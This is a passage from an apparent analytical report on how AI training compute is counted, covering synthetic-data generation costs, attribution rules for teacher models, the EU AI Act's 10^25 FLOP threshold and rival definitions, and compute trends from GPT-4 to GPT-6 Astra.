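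Phi-4 shows how uncertain an outside estimate of data-generation compute is. The model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data with GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but it gave no calculation for this estimate.

Abdin and colleagues report about 400 billion tokens of synthetic data, not counting repeats. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, spending 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP to generate that much text would take a model with about 260 billion active parameters. Their table of the final mixture lists 290 billion tokens of synthetic text and another 290 billion of rewritten web pages, which would imply about 180 billion parameters. Both parameter estimates ignore prompts, revisions and rejected drafts, so the model could be much smaller.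 OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. If it has 50 billion active parameters and generated each of the 400 billion tokens once, generation used only about 5% as much compute as pre-training.

Repeating the generated text reduced the compute needed to produce it. Phi-4 made 13.8 passes over the synthetic text and 5.2 over the rewritten web pages, so 580 billion distinct tokens supplied 5.5 trillion of the tokens it processed. Generating new text for every pass would have taken 9.5 times as much compute, well over twice the amount used for pre-training. In tests on smaller runs, twelve passes over synthetic text gave better results than four passes plus fresh web pages, although studies of repeated web text suggest that it has lost much of its value by the twelfth pass.

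### SYNTH: one corpus, several models

*It's All Training* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of SYNTH, an open corpus of almost 80 billion tokens from the AI company Pleias and several universities. The developers started with about 80 million tokens of seed text, mostly from Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small set of examples, which the developers used to fine-tune smaller open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 12B. These models then wrote the corpus.

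The project used 16,044 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, of which 6,144.6 produced the final corpus. The paper describes the rest as exploratory development. Its developers didn't record utilisation for every job, so they assumed 20%:

6,144.6 × 3,600 × 989.4 trillion × 0.2 = 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Estimating compute from the model's size and output gives a lower figure. A model with 12 billion parameters uses 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to write 80 billion tokens. Reading prompts could account for much of the difference, since some tasks supplied up to ten passages with each question. Generating text that was later rejected, or utilisation below 20%, could explain the rest.

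The GPU-hours exclude the 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran on Google's hardware and returned 133.2 million tokens. Google hasn't published the model's size, but even with a trillion active parameters, generating those tokens would take only 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 6% of the figure for the corpus. Prompts and any hidden reasoning would add to that.

Leaving out the compute used to train the models that generated the data matters far more. Google trained Gemma 3 12B on 12 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about 200 times the compute used to produce SYNTH. *Scaling with Collapse* gives a higher figure of 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be about 300 times as much as producing SYNTH.

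The developers divided the cost of the corpus equally among the four models they released, which gives 1,536 GPU-hours each. Pre-training the main model, which has 600 million parameters, took 843 GPU-hours. Its total depends on how many models share the corpus:

| Models sharing SYNTH | Generation per model (GPU-hours) | Total for the 600M model (GPU-hours) | Generation as a share of the total |
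|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,145 | 6,988 | 88% |
| 4 | 1,536 | 2,379 | 65% |
| 10 | 614 | 1,457 | 42% |
| 35 | 176 | 1,019 | 17% |
| 100 | 61 | 904 | 7% |

With 35 models, the total equals the 1,019 GPU-hours that the developers needed to train an otherwise identical model on FinePDFs-Edu, a corpus of human-written documents. That figure excludes the compute used to build the corpus. The model trained on SYNTH also scored 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even though the FinePDFs-Edu model had extra fine-tuning on questions and answers.

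Sharing the compute this way would force a database to keep revising old entries downwards, because SYNTH is public and each new model trained on it lowers the compute attributed to the earlier ones. The count of four models is also debatable, since the developers trained another 600M model on SYNTH without its reasoning traces, as an experiment. Including it would cut each model's share to 1,229 GPU-hours. An equal split also ignores how much each model used the corpus. One of the four processed about 199 billion tokens and another 50 billion, so if shares were proportional to tokens, theirs would be about 2,080 and 520 GPU-hours.

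### SYNPRO: when generation takes a fifth to a quarter of the total

Generating the training data doesn't always account for most of the compute used for a small model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) measures the compute used for generation in SYNPRO, a method for getting more out of a limited stock of human text. A generator with about 1 billion parameters rephrases each document or turns it into another form, such as a question and answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for text that is well written, faithful to the source and not yet learned by the model being trained. When that model stops improving, the researchers update the generator and produce a new batch.

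| Student | Training the generator (GPU-hours) | Running the generator (GPU-hours) | Pre-training the student (GPU-hours) | Generation as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 26 | 33 | 162 | 27% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 29 | 89 | 496 | 19% |

These shares have a different base from Phi-4's 25%, which is relative to pre-training compute alone. SYNPRO's generation compute is 36% and 24% of its pre-training compute.

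The fall from 27% to 19% follows from the arithmetic. Ignoring the generator's own training, prompts and rejected text,

generation / pre-training = (writer's parameters × tokens written) / (3 × student's parameters × tokens processed).

The generator stayed the same size while the student grew, so pre-training took a larger share of the total compute. Generation's share wouldn't shrink this way if a frontier developer used a generator as large as the student. If that generator produced half as many tokens as the student processed, generation would use a sixth as much compute as pre-training, regardless of the models' size.

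Yu and Xiong also report costs per 0.8 billion tokens of human text, which makes generation's share look much larger. On that basis, synthesis for the smaller student took 10.9 of 13.6 GPU-hours, or 80%. This counts only enough pre-training to process 0.8 billion tokens, but the full run processed 48 billion, so 27% is the right figure for the finished model.

Training the student on the same 0.8 billion tokens until it stopped improving helped as much as training it on 6.6 billion fresh tokens, and SYNPRO raised this to 34.1 billion. By this measure, the extra compute was well spent, since more passes over the original text would not have closed the gap.

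### Four attribution rules on one example

Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It then generates 1 trillion tokens for a student model, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A judge model with 10 billion parameters processes all of these tokens and selects half, which takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The student has 20 billion parameters and processes 10 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text during training, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

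A rule that assigns the student a share of the teacher's training compute must also specify how to calculate that share. Suppose the teacher generates 1,000 trillion tokens over its lifetime and ten students learn from it, each from its own synthetic corpus. A student trained on 1 trillion of those tokens is assigned a tenth of the teacher's training compute if we divide by students, or a thousandth if we divide by tokens generated.

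| Rule | Student's total (FLOP) | Multiple of its own training | Equivalent growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count nothing upstream | 1.20 × 10^24 | 1.0 | none |
| Count generation and filtering | 1.62 × 10^24 | 1.35 | about 2 months |
| Add a share of the teacher, by tokens written | 1.63 × 10^24 | 1.36 | about 2 months |
| Add a share of the teacher, by number of students | 2.82 × 10^24 | 2.4 | about 6 months |
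| Count everything | 1.36 × 10^25 | 11.4 | about 18 months |

The simplest rule, which Epoch AI's estimates follow, is to exclude all compute spent on producing the training data. This treats model-written text like human-written text, which adds no compute to the total either. However, the rule understates growth when the excluded compute rises relative to pre-training compute. If generation compute rose from zero to 25% of pre-training compute over two years, recorded growth of fivefold a year would correspond to actual growth of 5.6-fold a year.

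Erben and colleagues would also exclude the compute spent generating reusable synthetic text, though EU law mentions generating synthetic data among the activities that count. When a teacher model with fixed parameters supplies output probabilities, they would count the compute for running the teacher but not for training it. A developer could therefore lower its reported total by having the teacher write text instead of supplying probabilities. Generating SYNTH wouldn't count because it is a reusable dataset, but generating SYNPRO's later batches probably would, because the generator adapts them to what the student has yet to learn, much as AlphaGo Zero's games depended on its current network.

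Counting the compute used for generation and filtering best reflects the work performed, since the developer had to run those operations to obtain the text. Outsiders can rarely calculate this compute when a closed model generated the text. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built with 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute.

A student model's abilities give no firm basis for deciding how much of its teacher's training compute to count toward it. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o by 56% to 51% on GPQA and by 80% to 75% on MATH, but scored 3% against GPT-4o's 39% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. No single percentage can describe how much of the teacher's ability passed to the student. SYNPRO also casts doubt on counting a share of the teacher's compute. When Yu and Xiong built the generator from their own 400-million-parameter model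 instead of an outside one, the result was still worth 32.0 billion fresh tokens, compared with 34.1 billion with the outside model. Other models still scored the generator's output, but most of the benefit evidently didn't depend on using a stronger model to generate the data.

The main objection to counting everything is that it counts the same operations many times. In the example, training the teacher and its ten students and generating the synthetic data took 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If each student's entry includes the teacher's full training, the eleven entries add up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the compute actually used. Each student would also rank above its teacher on a chart of training compute, despite having a tenth of the parameters. If the students then generated training text for another generation, the entries for those models would include both earlier totals,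 and reported training compute would keep rising even if developers trained smaller and smaller models.

For models merged from several others that started from the same base, Erben and colleagues propose counting the base's compute once and adding only the compute specific to each model. Applied to synthetic data, this would stop a teacher's compute from being counted twice in one student's total, but it would still be counted in the totals of all the teacher's other students. Counting everything is therefore suitable for estimating what it would take to build one model from scratch, but those totals should never be added together or plotted as a trend.

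## The EU threshold of 10^25 operations: rules for what a developer must count

Under the EU AI Act, how a developer counts training compute can determine whether it has extra legal duties. Article 51(2) concerns general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If the "cumulative" compute used to train such a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model is then classed as having systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

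According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the compute used to train it. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The Act defines cumulative compute only loosely. Recital 111, an explanatory passage, covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

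### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters | Yes |
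| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
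| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The compute used to generate SYNTH, the open corpus described earlier, therefore doesn't count for any model trained on it. The compute used to generate Phi-4's synthetic data would count if Microsoft kept the data private. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its corpus, even though publishing doesn't change what a model learns from the text.

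Developers may count operations from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. Developers make the estimate before the main pre-training run begins and report it to two significant figures if the model will exceed the threshold.

The guidelines offer the 6ND rule for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A footnote defines "large" as having many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This is probably a mistake, because the usual condition compares the context with the model's width. Llama 3 405B would easily pass the footnote's test with a context of a million tokens, even though attention would then take several times as much arithmetic as everything else.

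### Who trained the model

The Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, even after release. A model can therefore exceed the threshold months after its launch if its developer adds more reinforcement learning.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. (The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.) The fallback limit is thus a hundred times higher for a model just above the systemic-risk line than for one just below it.

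The one-third rule also leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company used less than a third of the original amount. Apparently neither company would be responsible for a model above the threshold, although the first would have been if it had done all the training itself.

### Changes in 2026

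The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The threshold seems to have stayed at 10^25, despite pressure to change it. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, without a new law. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following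 months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as an effort to simplify the Act and reduce overlaps with other rules. In 2025, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from such simplification. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

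### Rival rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, published its own principles in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. The brief also counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and excludes recomputation. It leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If a developer makes several variants of one base model that exceed a threshold, it would report only the best one in each six-month period.

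Erben and colleagues, whose study for the JRC fed into the Commission's work, count computation by default. In doubtful cases, they ask whether the computation updates the final model's parameters and whether it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. It counts if either answer is yes, as with AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

They apply this test to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the version used for Tülu 3 405B, several models answer a set of prompts and another model grades the answers. Other developers could reuse the prompts, answers and grades, so the compute used to produce them doesn't count. The model in training and an earlier copy of it then calculate how probable each answer is. This calculation counts because the probabilities are specific to the model. Under the Commission's rule, generating the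 answers would count too, unless the developer published them.

Two further rules deal with measurement error. Developers would estimate compute both from the model and from the hardware, and regulators would use the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product). In the JRC study, one estimate was on average 1.4 times the other; with a gap of that size, the mean differs from each estimate by a factor of about 1.18. Developers could also leave out minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. Erben and colleagues consider this tolerable because thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by factors of ten.

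*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count far more, including data preparation, teacher models, failed branches and every operation the hardware performs, even multiplications by zero. It exempts open resources that a developer obtains free from others, and work done solely to reduce risks to society. It suggests counting anything the developer released in the previous six months or so, to stop developers from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. It also proposes a separate threshold for cost, since human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while model-written data is inexpensive but takes compute.

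Casper and colleagues argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers hide much of their work. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported a cost of less than $6 million, excluding the training of its R1-series teacher. The example is weaker than it looks, because according to DeepSeek's later figures, the whole R1 project used only 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training. The reported cost also excluded experiments and failed runs, which could easily have used much more compute than R1.

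California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded runs. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

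| Rules | Discarded runs | Private synthetic text | Training a teacher | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Excluded if only people learn from them | Included | Excluded | 30% error |
| Frontier Model Forum | Excluded | Not addressed | Not addressed | 5% for approximations |
| Erben and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded if reusable | Excluded | Items totalling under 20% |
| Casper and colleagues | Included | Included | Included unless open and from others | Reasonable estimates |
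| SB 53 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | None stated |

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under each set of rules

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much these differences can matter close to the line. It activates 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is just under 10^25. Anything else that takes more than about 3% as much compute as pre-training would put the model over the threshold. Reinforcement learning would reach 3% at about 760 billion tokens, assuming 8 operations per active parameter for each token that the model generates and learns from. R1-Zero generated roughly 21 to 53 billion tokens.

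The 3% margin is uncertain because DeepSeek's two figures are rounded. If the true values were 48.5 billion and 32.5 trillion, the margin would be nearly 6%. At 49.5 billion and 33.5 trillion, it would be only 0.5%. The 6ND rule also omits attention, which added 6 to 7% for Llama 3 405B. V4-Pro's attention is designed to need less arithmetic, but even half of that percentage would be enough to reach the threshold.

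The post-training is harder to classify. *DeepSeek-V4* describes separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one on examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The final model then learned from the specialists by on-policy distillation. The calculation below assumes values for four more quantities.

| Item | Basis | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
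|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Published parameters and tokens, 6ND rule | 9.70 |
| Training the specialists | **Assumed:** five specialists at 3% of pre-training each | 1.46 |
| Final distillation, including the teachers' forward passes | **Assumed:** 2% of pre-training | 0.19 |
| Private synthetic text for pre-training | **Assumed:** 2 trillion tokens, including rejected drafts, from a model with 37 billion active parameters | 0.15 |
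| Experiments and discarded runs | **Assumed:** as much as pre-training | 9.70 |

The rules then give these totals.

| Rules | Items included | Total (10^24 FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, with the 20% exemption | Pre-training | 9.70 | 3% below |
| Erben and colleagues, without the exemption | Pre-training, distillation | 9.90 | 1% below |
| Frontier Model Forum, specialists treated as separate models | Pre-training, distillation | 9.90 | 1% below |
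| Commission | Pre-training, distillation, private synthetic text | 10.04 | 0.4% above |
| Frontier Model Forum, specialists treated as part of the model | Pre-training, specialists, distillation | 11.4 | 14% above |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything | 21.2 | 112% above |

The largest total is 2.2 times the smallest, or about six months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. Under SB 53, the total would be 9.9 or 11.4, depending on whether the specialists count as modifications of the model. Both are about a tenth of California's threshold.

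The Frontier Model Forum appears twice because its brief doesn't cover distillation. The brief treats independently trained models as one model if the developer combines them and trains the result further. DeepSeek combined what the specialist models had learned but not their weights, so this principle may or may not apply.

The Commission's exclusion of parent models appears to cover the specialists. If DeepSeek had instead applied the same reinforcement learning directly to one model, all of it would count, and the total would rise to about 1.15 × 10^25. Part of the specialists' training would also count if DeepSeek started the final model from one specialist's weights. The way a developer organises post-training can therefore affect the legal total more than the amount of post-training does.

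The tolerances are wider than the margin in this case. With a 30% error, a reported figure of 9.7 × 10^24 could correspond to a true total anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. With the 20% exemption, a model whose true total was 1.21 × 10^25 could stay below the threshold. If a hardware-based estimate for V4-Pro's pre-training were 1.4 times the 6ND figure, the geometric mean of the two would be 1.15 × 10^25, and if it were 1.4 times lower, the mean would be 8.2 × 10^24. The Commission's own total of 1.004 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25 at two significant figures, which doesn't show whether the model is over the threshold.

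The classification has practical consequences. Developers of open-source models are exempt from several documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

### Disputes about purpose and about technique

Most of the disagreements arise because a total can stand for the model's capability, the cost of making it or the risk it poses. For example, a training program can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Doing this recomputation throughout the model adds a second forward pass, which raises the compute from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. For V4-Pro, this would add up to a third and bring pre-training to as much as 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual increase is probably smaller because DeepSeek's software lets developers choose which results to recompute. A measure of capability should exclude recomputation because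 it doesn't improve the model, but a measure of cost should include it because the chips still perform the extra operations.

It is less clear whether developers must count discarded runs. The Forum excludes them as irrelevant to the final model's capability, but Casper and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train several models and release the best one. This selection improves the released model. The Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains ten candidate models and releases one would count all ten, although the guidelines appear to treat such comparisons as research that informs people rather than the model.

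Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests is meant to reduce risk, but the Commission counts the compute because the training updates the model's parameters. A developer just under the threshold could cross it by adding such training and take on more duties. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety training to avoid discouraging it, but someone would then have to judge whether the training also made the model more capable.

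How to weight different number formats also depends on the purpose of the count. The Forum counts all operations equally because it considers their number the main driver of capability. A count used to estimate cost should give an 8-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one, because it takes less chip time. DeepSeek compares the running costs of its own models in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", a unit that adjusts for precision.

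The remaining differences are technical: whether to include attention, how to average two estimates and how much error to allow. Once regulators have chosen what the total should measure, these questions have better and worse answers, and regulators could settle them with a standard formula for each type of model. A formula can't settle whether to count failed experiments, because that depends on what regulators want the total to measure.

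### A weakening proxy that still finds large developers

Even a perfectly measured compute total may be a poor guide to capability. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two has weakened as developers have turned to synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use. They cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute.

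V4-Pro is a more recent example. In DeepSeek's own tests, its strongest reasoning mode beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks and was about three to six months behind the best models. Its pre-training took a quarter as much compute as Llama 3 405B's, a much weaker model from 2024 that is far above the EU threshold. A regulator who relied on pre-training compute alone would examine Llama 3 405B but miss V4-Pro.

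The threshold may also change what developers do, because it gives them a reason to prefer methods that use little counted compute. Any precise definition shows them which methods those are. By contrast, when a developer merges two independently trained models, their compute adds up, but the merged model's capabilities don't increase in proportion.

Erben and colleagues defend the threshold, arguing that no better proxy is available before a model's release. Developers plan their compute in advance, outsiders can check it against hardware, and it rises with spending. They also note that developers have tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less. They therefore recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

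This defence is convincing for the largest developers. A company that trains with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, is above 10^25 under every set of rules discussed here. The defence is less convincing for efficient developers such as DeepSeek, because the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That check could catch undercounting, but it would also flag developers that simply have better data or designs.

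A fixed threshold also captures more models every year. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, its ratio to the threshold grows tenfold every 17 months. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They also proposed keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, above Llama 3 405B and every total for V4-Pro in the table.

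### Legal totals as a time series

Compute totals counted under the EU rules would make a poor time series because they can change even when the model's training doesn't. Imprecision is not the main problem, since a 30% error equals only about two months of growth at fivefold a year, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most outside estimates.

Publishing synthetic data can make a developer's recorded compute grow more slowly than its actual compute. Suppose generating a developer's private synthetic data takes 25% as much compute as pre-training, and both amounts rise fivefold in a year. If the developer also keeps the second model's synthetic data private, the recorded total rises fivefold. If it publishes that data, the total rises only fourfold, because the compute used to generate the data is not counted.

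The definition of training compute also changes at the threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which presumably excludes generating synthetic text. Suppose one model takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train and 2 × 10^24 to generate its private synthetic text, and its successor takes 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24. If both amounts are counted for each model, compute rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, or by 22%. Under the Commission's definitions, it rises from 7 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, or by 57%, because only the second model exceeds the threshold and has its synthetic text counted.

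Developers also have a reason to keep training compute just below 10^25 operations, so models could cluster there for regulatory rather than technical reasons. The Commission expects to revise its list of exclusions as methods change, and developers may not have kept the records needed to recalculate the compute of older models.

An itemised account would be much more useful to forecasters than the total. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce auditable reports that list each activity and justify every estimate and exemption. If these reports gave separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning, data generation and discarded runs, analysts could calculate a total under any of the rules and apply the same rule to every year. The Commission already expects developers to document their assumptions, but it keeps confidential any business secrets it obtains through supervision.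 Forecasters would therefore depend on developers to publish the figures.

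## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: how the choice of measure changes the trend in compute

By outside estimates, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each numbered GPT model than for the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) makes this case for the final training run, the one that produced the released model.

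The hundredfold figure is a round number. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have brought GPT-5 to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the implied figure at 10^27 FLOP.

### Why GPT-5 may have taken less compute

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they allowed a developer to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, and illustrates the saving in dollars:

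- Without reasoning training: $200 million for pre-training + $2 million for post-training = $202 million
- With reasoning training: $20 million for pre-training + $2 million for post-training = $22 million

Only the ratio matters here. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million and thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. It doesn't claim that GPT-5 used a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

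The saving explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked time. Post-training on that scale needs a lot of specially prepared data and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

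Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them for users and experiments. Making models a hundred times larger every two years requires ten times as much capacity each year, which Josh You considered unrealistic.

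The evidence on GPT-4.5 comes from its hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Assuming 30% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 989 trillion × 0.3 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP,

and the high ends give 4 × 10^26. A central value of 2 × 10^26 is ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

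Even if GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, GPT-5 could rank higher under other counting rules. For example, if GPT-4.5 generated some of GPT-5's training data, a rule that adds all of a teacher model's training compute to the student's total would put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total when experiments are included.

### Four ways to draw the trend

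A forecaster could track the compute trend from 2023 to 2026 using the largest run, the best-performing model, the final run with its post-training, or all the compute used in development. The table splits the third measure in two to show the effect of post-training. All the figures are estimates, and the periods they cover vary with the available data.

| Measure | Change | Growth per year | Same rate for five years |
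|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, March 2023) to 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 3.0× | 240× |
| Best-performing model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) to under 6 × 10^25 (most leading models up to September 2025) | under 1.6× | under 9× |
| Final run, pre-training only | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) to about 2.5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, July 2025) | 3.0× | 240× |
| Final run with post-training | 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) to 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 4.0× | 1,000× |
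| Development compute, in dollars | $5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) to $9 billion (OpenAI, 2025) | 1.8× | 19× |

Compute for the largest training run grew quickly at first. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 followed five months later. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP according to Our World in Data. That is less than twice Grok 4's figure after 14 months, so growth slowed from fourfold a year to about 1.7-fold. The slowdown is uncertain because it rests on two estimates. If Astra's true figure were three times the estimate, growth since Grok 4 would be 4.5-fold a year.

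The training compute of the best-performing models barely grew until late 2025. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, were bigger but didn't clearly outperform the best of the others. Some of the evidence for this slow growth is circular, because Epoch AI inferred its compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) from benchmark scores.

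How the best model's compute changed next depends on which model was best in September 2026. Epoch AI's index puts Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By that ranking, the best model's compute rose at least fifteenfold in a year. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster using that index would need a compute figure for Fable 5.1. Anthropic has no model among the seven largest in Epoch AI's database, probably because its figures are missing, not because its runs are small.

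Post-training was a small share of GPT-4's training compute but a large share of Grok 4's. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, as Toby Ord's reading of xAI's launch chart implies, its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting post-training then raises the growth in compute between the two models from threefold to fourfold a year.

OpenAI's development compute kept rising even though the final training run shrank. Spending on development compute grew 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, although the 2025 figure is a projection reported by the news site The Information. The number of operations grew faster than spending because a dollar buys more computing each year.

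### How small a share the final run takes

The $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 covered final training runs as well as experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total. They also calculated this share for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research and development spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

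| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies reported the spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs from training compute:

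cost = FLOP / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

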